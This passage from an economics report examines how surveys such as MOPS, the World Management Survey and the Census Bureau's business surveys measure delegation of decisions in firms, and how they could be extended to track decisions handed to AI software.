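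Double scoring of the same call, which the World Management Survey also uses, shows whether interviewers apply the scoring grid the same way. It can't detect when a manager misunderstood a question or exaggerated, because both interviewers hear the same answer.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MOPS: two people at the same plant, about 500 plants | Management score | Correlation 0.55 |
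| MOPS: answers for 2010 given at the time and from memory in 2015 | Management score | Correlation 0.48 |
| World Management Survey: second interviews | Management score | Error share 49% |
| World Management Survey against MOPS, same firms | Management score | Correlation 0.26 |
| World Management Survey: managers at two plants of one firm, 72 firms | Decision rights | Correlation 0.51 |

The correlation of 0.48 between fresh and remembered answers covers only respondents who had joined the plant by 2008, and the researchers accept remembered scores only from people who had worked there for at least seven years. People with less time at the plant may have made up their remembered answers. In tests of the online form, some people thought they had to clear every warning about a blank answer before they could move on. Buffington and colleagues caution that some respondents may have felt obliged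 to give answers for 2010 even if their plant did not exist then.

The figure of 0.26 may be low for reasons other than error. The two surveys are scored differently, the researchers had to match firms by name and address, and the telephone interviews date from 2004 and 2006, while most of the MOPS answers describe 2010 and 2015.

Only the last row of the table concerns decision rights. In their 2012 study of decentralization, Bloom and colleagues had different interviewers call a second manager at another plant of the same firm. Two plants of one company may really differ in how much freedom they have, so some of the disagreement between managers may not be error. If the errors in the two interviews are unrelated, error accounts for at most about 49 percent of the variation in scores. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 72 pairs, and a standard calculation puts the true correlation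 between about 0.3 and 0.7. The managers disagreed no more about very centralized or very decentralized firms than about others, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the extreme scores are not flukes.

Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate measurement error for the MOPS management score, but MOPS has no such estimate for its decision-right items. Researchers with access to the data could calculate one, since the 500 double forms from 2010 included those items.

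### When errors cancel and when they don't

If about half of the variation is noise, a single plant's score is an unreliable measure of that plant. The usual defence is that statistics offices publish averages, in which random errors largely cancel. For example, if decentralization scores from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.20 and half of their variance is error, the typical error for one plant is about 0.14. Averaging over 8,000 plants divides that error by the square root of 8,000, which reduces it to less than 0.002.

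Averages for groups of plants are also reliable, provided that the errors do not depend on the group. For the management score, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between two respondents at the same plant was no wider at large plants than at small ones, and had no link with productivity or the age of the firm. Random error does affect estimates of how one thing varies with another. It pulls the estimated link between the management score and output towards zero, so the estimate doubled once the researchers removed the error. Random error alone therefore makes published links between such scores and performance more likely to be too weak than too strong.

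Changes at individual plants are even harder to measure, because a plant's true score usually moves slowly while each wave brings new errors. Suppose 55 percent of the variation in each wave is real, and plants' true scores have a correlation of 0.8 from one wave to the next. Error then accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in measured changes. A survey could therefore show reliably that firms on average had handed more decisions to AI systems, but be of little use for identifying which firms had done so.

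A larger sample does not help if the errors run in one direction. If every plant manager overstates her freedom by 0.1, the average is 0.1 too high whether 80 plants answer or 80,000. The standard errors that the U.S. Census Bureau publishes would not reveal this bias. According to the Bureau's methodology for 2021, they cover only the error that comes from surveying a sample of plants, and the Bureau did not directly measure other kinds of error.

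If all plants exaggerate equally in every wave, the differences between them and the trend over time remain correct. The 2019 study tested for one kind of bias, managers "talking up" their practices. Among plants where the same person answered in 2010 and 2015, the link between changes in management and changes in productivity was 0.105, against 0.079 among all plants that answered in both years. The margins of error are wide enough to treat the two figures as similar, so a change of respondent does not seem to drive the result. That check would miss a change in which answers sound good. Managers might overstate their use of AI in one wave because it looks modern, and overstate human control in the next because the press has turned hostile. The survey would then show people taking back authority even though their actual authority had not changed.

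Honest mistakes can also bias a total when nearly all plants belong in the same category. Suppose that 20 plants in 1,000 let software set prices without anyone checking, and that 3 percent of respondents in each group tick the wrong box. About 19 of the 20 answer correctly, but about 29 of the other 980 say yes by mistake. The survey therefore counts about 49 such plants instead of 20, and more than half of them are errors. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias.

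## What the answers have shown about firms and technology

Noisy answers can still be useful if the decentralization index varies as theories of delegation predict. Otherwise, there would be little point in copying its questions for AI. Economists have compared the index with how much people in a region trust strangers, firms' sales in a recession, and the software and robots firms buy.

### Trust between headquarters and plant

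A chief executive who lets plant managers choose their own equipment risks one of them taking a bribe from a seller. If she expects managers to be honest, she will delegate more and can use the time saved to run more plants. For example, if she can deal with 100 problems a month, she can run ten plants that each refer ten problems to her, or twenty that each refer five. In a 2012 study, Bloom and colleagues modeled this reasoning and predicted that firms in more trusting places delegate more and grow larger.

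They tested both predictions on interviews with almost 4,000 firms in twelve countries. To measure trust, they used the World Values Survey, which asks people whether most others can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. They assigned each firm the share of trusting answers in the region of its headquarters, since headquarters decides what to delegate. Firms based in high-trust regions gave their plants significantly more freedom than firms based elsewhere in the same country, and high-trust regions had larger firms. Firms were most decentralized in the United States and northern Europe and most centralized in southern Europe and Asia.

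Regions differ in more than trust, and the researchers could not control for every difference, so they turned to plants owned by multinationals. A Swedish-owned plant and a French-owned plant in California face the same laws and hire from the same labour market, but trust is much higher in Sweden than in France. The Swedish-owned plant would typically have more freedom to make its own decisions. The researchers also found that plants were more decentralized when people in the parent company's country had more trust specifically in people from the plant's country.

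Something else might still explain that link, so they used religious similarity between the two countries as an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Countries with similar religions tend to trust each other more, and firms do not choose their country's religion. The result held when they used this instrument.

The weak point is the assumption that shared religion affects delegation only through trust. Countries that share a religion often share a legal tradition or business customs, and a head office may find it easier to delegate to managers whose habits it understands, whether or not it trusts them. The survey question is also about trust in people in general, while a chief executive may have known her plant manager for years. However, the link between trust and delegation was weaker where headquarters and plant shared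 a site, which fits the trust explanation because an executive on the same site can see what the manager is doing.

Whether trust is the true cause matters less for judging the index. The trust data came from different people in a separate survey and were mostly collected years before the interviews, so random error in the managers' answers could not have produced a link between those answers and trust.

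### Decentralized firms in the crisis of 2008 and 2009

Should a company in a recession pull decisions back to headquarters? The Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, recommended centralizing in June 2009 and the opposite in August. Aghion and colleagues showed that either piece of advice could be right. In their model, what headquarters gains by keeping a decision for itself is

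gain = P × (1 − α) × k − C

Here 1 − α is the probability that the plant manager wants something different from what is best for the company, and k is what the company loses if the manager gets it. P is the probability that headquarters spots the bad choice in time to correct it, and C is the cost of watching closely enough to do so.

Suppose headquarters and a plant manager disagree 30 percent of the time, a bad choice costs $1 million (k), and monitoring costs $100,000. If headquarters catches half of the bad choices (P = 0.5), it gains $50,000 by centralizing. In a recession, markets become turbulent, so a poor result is weaker evidence of a bad choice by the manager, and P falls. At P = 0.2, centralizing loses $40,000. But a recession also requires closures and layoffs that plant managers resist, which raises k. If k doubles to $2 million while P is 0.2, centralizing gains $20,000.

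Theory could not settle the question, so the researchers looked at what happened to 1,330 firms in ten countries from the 2006 telephone interviews and to the 8,774 American plants in their MOPS sample. They measured how hard the crisis hit each industry by the change in its exports, which depend mostly on demand in other countries. For the American plants, they used exports of the products each plant made.

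Among firms interviewed by telephone in industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2 percent a year at the more decentralized firms and by 11.8 percent at the more centralized ones. Where exports held up, the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The same comparison among the American plants gave a difference of 3.5 points, close to the 3.6 points among the interviewed firms.

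They estimated that for each 1 percent fall in exports, the average firm lost 0.062 percent of its sales a year, while a firm one standard deviation more decentralized than average lost 0.020 percent. A 20 percent fall in exports, roughly that of 2009, would therefore mean a loss of 1.2 percent for the average firm and 0.4 percent for the more decentralized one. The advantage of decentralization disappears in industries whose exports grow by more than about 8 percent a year.

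The researchers base their causal claim on timing. They assume that before the crisis each firm had chosen the degree of delegation that suited the conditions it expected. The crisis then took firms by surprise, and they could not reorganise quickly. Repeat surveys support this last point, since a firm's index changes slowly. If decentralized firms had always done better in the industries that the crisis later hit, they should also have grown faster there between 2002 and 2008, but they did not. The gap opened in 2008 and had closed about five years later. The pattern also held among plants of the same company, which rules out company-wide explanations such as an unusually able chief executive.

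The main weakness is that decentralization was not randomly assigned across firms, and the researchers found no credible instrument for it. They considered regional trust, which the 2012 study had linked to delegation. Firms in high-trust regions came through the crisis better, but trust could have helped them in other ways, perhaps by making suppliers willing to give them longer to pay. Some unmeasured trait of decentralized plants may therefore explain part of the result.

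The American data have two problems. Managers described 2005 from memory, and those whose plants had done well might have remembered more freedom than they had. The survey also missed plants that closed in the crisis. The telephone data avoid both problems because the interviews took place in 2006, before the crisis. In those data, decentralized firms in the worst-hit industries were also less likely to go bankrupt. The two surveys have different flaws, so their nearly identical results are reassuring.

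To test whether turbulence explains the advantage, the researchers counted how many products plants added or dropped between five-yearly censuses. A plant with four products that drops one and adds one has a churn of 0.5 (two changes divided by four products). Plants in the fifth of industries with the most churn had an index about 0.2 standard deviations higher than plants in the fifth with the least. The link was strongest for decisions on new products and on sales and marketing, where a plant manager's local knowledge should matter most. This is evidence that the individual items, as well as the index, measure what they are meant to.

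### Software that informs and software that connects

The model behind the trust study also applies to technology. A company can teach its plant managers to solve problems themselves or have them ask headquarters. Technology favours the first when it makes knowledge easier to acquire and the second when it makes asking easier. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two jobs. A nurse with good diagnostic information can now treat patients who once needed a doctor. An ambassador could once decide on war and peace because letters home took too long, but now telephones the ministry for instructions.

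They matched the World Management Survey interviews with a marketing company's records of the software in use at each firm, for a sample of up to 950 plants in the United States and Europe. The relevant technologies are enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and intranets. ERP software combines a company's data on orders, stocks, production and finance in one system, so a plant manager can look up what she once had to ask about. An intranet connects a company's sites and makes it easy to pass questions up to senior managers.

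Plant managers in firms with ERP scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on autonomy than those in similar firms without it. Managers in firms with an intranet scored about 0.19 lower than those in similar firms without one. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.36 for ERP and close to zero for intranets.

A firm that installed both would end up roughly where it started, and the number of computers per worker was not clearly linked to autonomy. A survey that asked only whether a firm used "information technology" would have missed both effects. A count of firms that use AI could hide opposite effects in the same way.

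Other theories also connect technology with delegation, and the opposite signs help to tell them apart.

| If technology mainly… | ERP should give plant managers | Intranets should give plant managers |
|---|---|---|
| makes knowledge and questions cheaper | more autonomy | less autonomy |
| helps plants coordinate with each other | more autonomy | more autonomy |
| tells headquarters what plants are doing | less autonomy | less autonomy |
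| *Estimated link* | *more autonomy* | *less autonomy* |

The table simplifies the third theory. Better measures of a plant's results, rather than its managers' conduct, could encourage headquarters to delegate and pay for performance.

Firms choose their software, so Bloom and colleagues needed something that affected adoption without affecting delegation directly. For ERP they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader, is based, because firms nearer to it were more likely to have such a system. For intranets they compared industries that depend heavily on them with industries that don't, in countries where regulation makes telecommunications expensive and countries where it makes them cheap. The links between the technologies and delegation became stronger with both instruments.

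The trust study reveals a possible weakness in using distance from Walldorf to capture the spread of ERP. Trust and delegation both vary across European regions. If both happen to be higher near south-western Germany, distance will also pick up some of that difference. The controls for country and workforce education reduce this risk but can't remove it.

### Predictive analytics and the return of decisions to headquarters

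Predictive analytics uses statistical or algorithmic models to forecast future or unknown events from data, such as next month's demand or the likelihood that a machine will fail. MOPS asks about it separately from AI, but it is the closest to AI of the technologies that researchers have compared with decision rights.

Predictive analytics could shift authority toward plants or toward headquarters. Forecasts might help a plant manager act faster on local conditions, but headquarters can read the same forecasts just as easily. Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, studied more than 25,000 MOPS plants and found that greater use of analytics was associated with fewer decision rights for local managers. An earlier version, the Census Bureau working paper *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), compares 2010 with 2015.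 In plants that used analytics more, headquarters tended to decide what data to collect, and payroll for plant management was lower.

*Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary from the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, reports that headquarters took more control of hiring, promotion and pay, and of advertising, pricing and new products. Eva Labro, one of the researchers, explains there that data can replace the plant manager's "private informational advantage". If headquarters can forecast local demand, it has less need for a local manager who knows the customers.

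Plant managers also faced more accurate targets, and their bonuses and careers depended more on meeting them, so they were accountable for results they had less say over. The plants were more efficient, with lower inventories and more shipments. They also made a narrower range of products and used more temporary and flexible workers.

This may be compatible with the finding that ERP goes with more autonomy for plant managers. Perhaps an ERP system mainly gives the manager facts that she still has to interpret, while a predictive model's output needs less interpretation, so headquarters can use it without knowing the plant. That would also fit the model in which technology makes knowledge easier to acquire and questions easier to ask, since a forecast does both and the net effect on autonomy could go in either direction. The two studies differ too much in period, sample and measures for anyone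 to be sure.

The MOPS results also don't prove that analytics caused the centralization. Causation could run the other way, because a head office that already wants tighter control has good reason to buy forecasting tools. A third factor could also drive both. The working paper reports that analytics use was greatest in younger plants, professionally managed firms, plants with more educated workers, and stable industries. Stability is a particular problem because the study of the crisis found that plants delegate less where products change little, so these plants might have been centralized with or without analytics. Researchers can adjust for stability and other measured traits, but not for unmeasured ones.

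Who fills in the form could also affect the answers, because one person usually reports both how much the plant uses analytics and who makes the decisions. A controller who works with forecasts every day and answers to the finance chief at headquarters may notice both the models and the headquarters decisions more than a production manager would.

The comparison is also mostly between heavier and lighter users of predictive analytics, because few plants used none. *The power of prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) reports that more than 70 percent of plants already used some by 2010.

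The researchers tried to test whether the relationship was causal, and they report that the results hold in a version of the analysis based on increased government demand for data. The logic is that a plant that must collect data for a regulator gets the raw material for analytics without having sought it, so having the data doesn't reflect a wish at headquarters to centralize. This strengthens the causal case, but regulation can also affect authority directly. A company that faces fines for wrong emissions figures may want headquarters to approve more of what the plant does, whether or not anyone uses the figures to build a model.

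The Kenan Institute's claim that companies used the data "to take more control" is stronger than the evidence supports. It is safer to say that centralization and analytics increased together in a very large sample, for plausible reasons, and that the size of the causal effect is uncertain.

### Robots and the managers in the middle

Most of the findings so far concern the boundary between headquarters and the plant. In their study of ERP and intranets, Bloom and colleagues also looked inside the plant and found that production workers had more autonomy where firms used computer-assisted design and manufacturing software. Dixon (2020) tracked authority across three levels of a firm in *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, a Statistics Canada paper. Dixon, Hong and Wu published a journal version, *The Robot Revolution*, in 2021.

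Canada makes few industrial robots, so customs records of imports show fairly well which firms bought them. Dixon linked these purchases to a government survey of 3,981 workplaces, covering 2001 to 2006, that included questions about who normally made certain decisions. Dixon used the answers for two decisions, training and the choice of production technology, and sorted them into three levels: ordinary employees, managers and supervisors, and owners or corporate headquarters.

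After firms invested in robots, some decisions moved from managers up to owners or headquarters, and others moved down to production workers. Firms with robots employed more people in total but fewer managers, and each remaining manager supervised more workers. Dixon attributes this to robots making fewer errors than people and producing more consistent quality, which leaves managers less to check.

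An index that placed each decision on a scale from headquarters to the plant would hide much of this. If one decision moved from a manager up to headquarters and another from a manager down to a worker, the index would record only the first, because the manager and the worker are both at the plant. A survey about AI should therefore ask separately about each group that might gain or lose a decision.

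Dixon compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms that buy robots and firms that don't. It doesn't remove other changes that happen when a firm buys robots. For example, a new production director may buy robots and reorganise management in the same year. The paper uses an instrument based on robot prices and the kinds of manual work in each industry for its estimate of total employment, but not for its results on decision rights. Those results cover only two kinds of decision in the early 2000s, when a typical robot welded car bodies or stacked boxes.

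### Decisions that pass to the software itself

In all of these studies, respondents can assign decisions only to people. They can report that authority moved from a plant manager to headquarters, or from a supervisor to a production worker, but not that it moved to a program. Researchers can therefore see how people divide decisions after software arrives, but respondents have to attribute any decision the software now makes to people.

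Bloom and colleagues consider automation as an alternative to their own theory. They extend their model so that a machine takes over the most routine tasks, which leaves the worker with fewer tasks and the manager with the same number as before. They would expect this to appear in their data as a fall in the worker's autonomy.

Suppose workers settle 60 of every 100 production questions and managers settle 40. A machine then takes over 30 of the workers' questions. Workers now settle 43 percent of the 70 questions left to people, down from 60 percent. A manager who answers the survey honestly will report that managers now make most of the decisions. Authority will appear to have moved from workers to managers, although the managers decide nothing that they didn't decide before.

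In *HR analytics*, a study of how Swiss organisations assign decisions, Lehmann (2026) notes that software for analysing staff data can "even take over decision-making processes", and counts this as a force for centralization. That may be reasonable if headquarters sets the rules that the software follows. It is less reasonable if a model has learned from past hires which applicants to reject and nobody at headquarters could explain the rejections.

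If headquarters starts to apply a model's recommended prices without looking at them, the plant's answer on pricing changes from "only at this establishment" to "only at headquarters", just as it would if a pricing manager at headquarters had taken over the job. Part of the centralization that Labro and colleagues found could be of this kind, though there is no way to tell how much from the MOPS answers. The share may be small, because forecasts usually inform a person who then decides.

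The opposite error can occur when software takes over part of a decision but the index stays the same. Suppose a plant manager hires ten people a year from 1,000 applicants. She buys software that rejects 900 of them before she sees them and ranks the rest, and she interviews the top 30. She still ticks "only at this establishment" for hiring because she makes every appointment herself and headquarters has no part in it, so the index doesn't change.

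These errors matter for using existing data to track gradual disempowerment. If plant managers' scores fell across several waves, a researcher could not tell whether people at headquarters had gained the authority or people in general had lost it. She also could not conclude from level scores that plant managers had kept their authority.

Payroll figures might give an indirect clue about whether software is making decisions. If a company has fewer managers both at the plant and at headquarters but makes as many decisions as before, software has probably taken over some of the work. But the number of managers may also fall because some decisions are no longer needed. Dixon gives this kind of explanation for why firms with robots have fewer managers, since supervisors have fewer faults to deal with when machines make fewer mistakes.

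Some companies hold better evidence. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of a car-parts retailer that sells nearly half a million parts, of which an average store has room for about 25,000. A predictive model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can reject or change its recommendations. They did so for about 48 percent of them. The researchers could calculate this because the company's data included both the model's recommendations and the managers' final choices.

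## What the Census Bureau has asked about AI, and where a new question could go

Few companies could give a surveyor a figure like that retailer's 48 percent, so a survey of thousands of firms has to ask simpler questions. The Census Bureau first added questions about AI to the MOPS in the 2021 wave, when it expanded the section on data and renamed it "Data, Decision Making, and Artificial Intelligence". The bureau told the budget office that it wanted statistics on "the use of frontier technologies for decision making", but it asked plants how much they used AI, not which decisions they left to it.

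### The 2021 module and its definition of AI

The Bureau asked how far each of six named business functions relied on AI: not at all, up to 50 percent, more than 50 percent, or nearly all. A separate block of questions covered specific technologies. The main study of the answers is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by economists who helped the Bureau collect them.

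In the form's definition of AI, the system's objective is "determined by humans". The survey's designers added those words because trial respondents resisted the idea of systems choosing their own objectives.

The phrase matters because a decision includes both an aim and a choice of how to reach it. Suppose headquarters tells a pricing program to earn the highest margin it can without losing more than 2 percent of sales, and the program then picks ten thousand prices. The definition fits this case because people determined the objective, but it doesn't limit how much the program decides.

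If a company tells an AI agent to improve a plant's results, and the agent concludes that the plant should stop taking small orders, a respondent might feel that the agent chose its own aim. But the definition requires that people determine an AI system's objective. She could leave the agent out as something other than AI, or count it and accept that people determined its objective. Neither answer would show that a system had begun to set aims, so a question on authority that reused the definition would leave respondents no way to report it.

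The phrase also does not specify which humans it refers to. A vendor's engineers may have set a scheduling program's objective, and the plant manager may never have seen it written down.

The designers had a good reason for the wording. They needed to count use, and a respondent who finds a definition far-fetched may answer "not at all" for a system she uses every day. In a survey about authority, people who balk at the idea in a definition may also balk at ticking a box that gives a decision to an AI system, and the survey would then undercount such decisions. Attitudes may have changed since those interviews, now that many companies use AI agents, so the phrase should be tested again.

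The Bureau has defined AI rather differently elsewhere. For its 2019 Annual Business Survey, which goes to companies in many industries, it described AI as machines able to "determine response, and act appropriately in their environment", according to the Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023). In this definition the machine determines the response, and no one is specified as setting its aim.

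### Two plants with the same answer

McElheran and colleagues illustrate industrial AI with a camera system that inspects finished products for defects too subtle for people to notice quickly. Two foundries could use such a system on most of their castings in different ways. At one, the camera marks suspect castings, and an inspector looks at each and decides whether to scrap it. At the other, the camera triggers an arm that drops suspect castings into the scrap bin without anyone checking them. If the Bureau asked how much inspection relied on AI, both foundries could truthfully give the same answer, "more than 50 percent".

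How often the inspector at the first foundry overrules the camera would not change the answer either. Reliance can also grow while authority stays the same, for example if the foundry installs more cameras and hires more inspectors to check them.

No wave of MOPS appears to have asked whether a person or an AI system makes a given decision. On the 2021 form, the table on where decisions are made lists only locations. A new module on purchased services covers whether the plant's own employees, contractors, temporary staff or leased workers do certain jobs, but software isn't among the choices.

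### A baseline from before ChatGPT

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of plants used AI at all in 2021, based on data from about 28,500 plants. Adoption was far lower after adjusting for how intensively each plant used AI. For example, a hypothetical plant might rely on AI for up to 50 percent of one function and not at all for the other five. A simple count treats it as a user, but if "up to 50 percent" is taken as 25 percent, its average reliance across the six functions is about 4 percent.

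The Bureau planned to mail the survey in May 2022 and close it in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure is therefore a baseline for older kinds of AI, such as machine vision. It also covers only manufacturing plants and excludes small and medium-sized companies with one location, so the difference between it and a 2026 figure for all American businesses would not measure growth.

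Plants were more likely to use AI if they were larger, had more structured management, or already used cloud computing and predictive analytics. Plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. Heavier users of predictive analytics also tended to leave more decisions to headquarters, so a researcher who found that AI-using plants were unusually centralized would have to rule out predictive analytics as the reason.

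The 2025 study shows the benefit of asking about AI and management on the same form. McElheran and colleagues linked the answers to Census and tax records and found that a plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had productivity about 1.3 percentage points lower. Plants that expect to benefit from AI are more likely to adopt it, which would hide part of the loss. To correct for this, the researchers used reported shortages of AI skills as an instrument, and the estimated loss rose to around 60 points. That figure is doubtful because a plant short of AI skills may also lack other skills that affect its output. Plants that had adopted AI by 2017 and survived grew faster than others up to 2021, so the losses seem to occur in the early years of adoption.

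Older plants that adopted AI tended to drop practices such as monitoring performance indicators and production targets, which accounted for about a third of their loss. McElheran and colleagues read this as a sign of disruption, but the MOPS answers can't rule out that managers stopped reviewing some indicators because a system now monitors them and adjusts the machines by itself. A plant's structured management score would fall in both cases, but a decision would have passed to software only in the second. A question about who responds to the indicators would help distinguish the two cases.

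### What the Bureau has asked since 2021

Since then the Bureau has asked most about AI in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It added extra questions, known as the AI supplement, for rounds between November 17, 2025 and February 8, 2026 (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). It had tested them in two rounds of cognitive interviews, ending in June 2025. In a request to the budget office, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (Census Bureau, 2025), it estimated that the longer form would take 20 minutes. The ordinary one takes about nine.

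The questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) defines AI as performing "tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as decision-making", and its examples include "decision making systems". But the Bureau didn't ask respondents what AI decided at their company.

Respondents first marked which of 15 business functions, from production to legal work, had used AI in the last six months. They then marked whether the business had used AI to "perform a task previously done by an employee", to "supplement or enhance" an employee's task, or to introduce a new task. Those who marked the first use reported whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. Other questions covered total employment, training, purchases, and what employees used generative AI for.

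The distinction between performing a task and supplementing one comes closest to measuring autonomy, but it concerns who does the work. Software that types up telephone orders performs a task that an employee used to do, but decides almost nothing. Software that recommends which customers should get credit supplements a clerk's task. If the clerk accepts every recommendation, the software has real authority over credit, though its formal role is to assist. A researcher who took "perform" to mean that AI decides and "supplement" to mean that a person does would misclassify both cases.

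*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of firms in the supplement used AI to augment tasks and that only 2 percent reported job cuts. These figures are reassuring about employment, but they don't show whether people still made the decisions. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent).

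In some firms, employees used AI even though the firm did not report using it in any business function. If a purchasing clerk pastes three bids into a chatbot and orders from the supplier it recommends, she has in effect handed over a decision that her employer never delegated. The person who fills in the survey may not know about this, and rewording the question would not fix that.

The supplement had no question on who approves what an AI system produces, whether staff may override it, or what it may do without permission. The listed reasons for not planning to use AI include cost, privacy, bias and lack of skills, but a firm that wanted to keep decisions in human hands would have to write that in under "Other".

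After the supplement ended, the Bureau kept asking its main question every two weeks. The share of businesses using AI was 24.6 percent in the last round before the wording changed from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". It was 24.2 percent in the first round after the change and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to November 1, according to Kent Applied, so the new name has not visibly changed the main result. The share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

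The revised question gives "AI-powered forecasting or pricing" as an example of use. MOPS asks plants where pricing decisions are made, so the revised question links AI to a decision that MOPS covers, but it does not ask who sets the prices.

An earlier rewording had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September of that year about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees said they did. It then asked about AI in any business function, and by February 2026 the share was around 30 percent, as Willison calculated. Some of the increase may be real, but most of it came with the new wording. The Bureau has changed its main AI question twice in a year, which would be a serious drawback for measuring a slow shift in authority.

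In September 2026 the Bureau proposed repeating the AI supplement with minor adjustments and making three AI questions part of the regular form, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary of the official notice by the training company Learn Laws. The questions would go only to firms that report using AI, and they cover the use of generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees, and its effect on new employees. None is about authority, though the Bureau is also looking for other AI topics to add later. As of early December 2026, the budget office does not appear to have announced a decision.

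### Where a new question could go

The Census Bureau is unlikely to create a special survey of AI decision rights. According to a chapter on its technology surveys from the Center for Economic Studies, the Bureau's economists normally measure technology by adding questions to existing surveys, and the Survey of Manufacturing Technology has been the only exception. The realistic places for a new question are the Bureau's current business surveys, a revived MOPS, and a panel that researchers run themselves.

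| Possible place | Who answers | Required by law | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPS | Manufacturing plants | Yes | About every five years so far |
| BTOS | Businesses of all sizes, outside farming | No | Every 12 weeks for a year |
| Annual Business Survey | Companies | Yes | Yearly |
| Private panel, such as the one Yotzov and colleagues used | Senior executives | No | Whenever the researchers have funds |

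The MOPS would be the natural place for a new question, because it already includes questions on both decision rights and AI. For the 2021 wave, the U.S. Census Bureau expected about 51,000 plants to spend 45 minutes each, or 38,250 hours in all. It valued that time at $39.26 an hour, the average accountant's wage, for a total of about $1.5 million. Running the survey cost an estimated $1.58 million more. The University of Chicago's business school and two parts of Stanford University contributed about $1.43 million of this in money and services, and the Bureau paid the remaining $158,419.

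One extra minute per plant would add 850 hours, worth about $33,000 at the same wage. Adding a question to an existing wave is therefore cheap, but the wave itself needs funding, and universities provided 90 percent of it last time.

It is doubtful that MOPS will have another wave soon. It drew its sample from the Annual Survey of Manufactures. The Census Project's *FRN on Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) reports that the Bureau has merged that survey and six others into a new one, which has run since survey year 2023, according to the clearance record for the Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026). A future MOPS would need a new way to pick its plants, and could perhaps use the next economic census, which the Bureau will carry out in 2028 for the year 2027.

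A five-year cycle would put the next wave at about 2026, but the Census Bureau's *Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* page lists nothing newer than 2021, and the latest letters on the Bureau's page for respondents are from that wave. *Census Bureau Mandates Three Key Business Surveys for 2026* (Learn Laws, 2026) describes the three mandatory business surveys that the Bureau announced for 2026, and MOPS is not one of them. That absence alone would be weak evidence that no new wave is planned, because the Bureau collected the 2021 answers in 2022. But the Bureau had published its plans for the 2021 wave by July 2021, ten months before it sent the first letters. If a 2026 wave were on the same timetable, its plans should be public by now.

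A question about AI authority might also meet more opposition than the old items did. The only public comment on the 2021 plans came from the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small firms, which questioned whether the survey was necessary and legal, and how much work it would cause. The Bureau told the budget office that MOPS contains no sensitive questions. But a company that lets software reject job applicants could consider a question about that practice sensitive because of possible lawsuits, even though the law keeps its answers confidential.

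A big advantage of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is that it can include small businesses that MOPS leaves out, such as a workshop with thirty employees. Answering is voluntary, and the Bureau replaces the whole sample after a year, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. A firm therefore answers four or five times at most. A year is long enough to catch a company that hands pricing to software in March and takes it back in September, but too short to follow one for a decade. Respondents also answer for all of the company's locations at once, so the survey couldn't show whether a plant and its headquarters had given AI different amounts of authority.

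The Bureau has already tried to move one MOPS question to BTOS, as *Measuring Subjective Business Uncertainty Using Census Bureau Business Surveys* (Breaux and Foster, 2026) recounts. In MOPS, plants describe five possible future outcomes and how likely each is, and researchers calculate the plant's uncertainty from how widely the outcomes spread. Attempts to repeat this on two other Census surveys failed. The method could not work in BTOS either, because respondents only choose between answers such as "increased" and "decreased". The team tried to infer uncertainty from how much the answers varied, but found the result unpersuasive. It then wrote a direct question and tested it in interviews. The changes the Bureau proposed in September include a new question on uncertainty.

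Questions about authority would probably need the same reduction. Six decisions with several answers each, plus an approval threshold, would not fit easily into a 24-question form that takes nine minutes, but one question about one common decision might. The AI supplement has more room, and the Bureau wants to repeat it.

**The yearly surveys.** The Annual Business Survey has included AI questions before, and its timing may be better than that of any other official survey. The Census Project lists a notice from late October 2026 in which the Bureau asks for comments on revisions to it. In the previous round, the Bureau asked for comments in September 2025 and again in February 2026, the budget office approved the survey in May, and the forms went out from July (Census Bureau 2026). Anyone who wants a question on AI authority in the 2027 form would have to propose it about now. However, the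 survey is already long, since the Bureau merged its survey of corporate research spending into it in 2026.

The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which absorbed the manufacturing survey, is a poorer fit. It mainly collects amounts such as sales, payroll and equipment, and it already takes its 358,750 respondents more than two hours each on average. When the Bureau planned to drop some details on software spending, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged it to keep them, add an item on AI spending and test more AI questions. A spending figure could show how much a company paid for a pricing program, but not whether anyone still checks the prices the program sets.

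Researchers who run a private panel need no federal clearance and can change a question within weeks. Yotzov and colleagues funded theirs with grants from a British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford programme, and they had partners at several central banks, which few other teams could count on. A weakness of their panel is that nobody has to answer. It also surveys senior executives, who may know the company's AI policy better than what happens on a night shift. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

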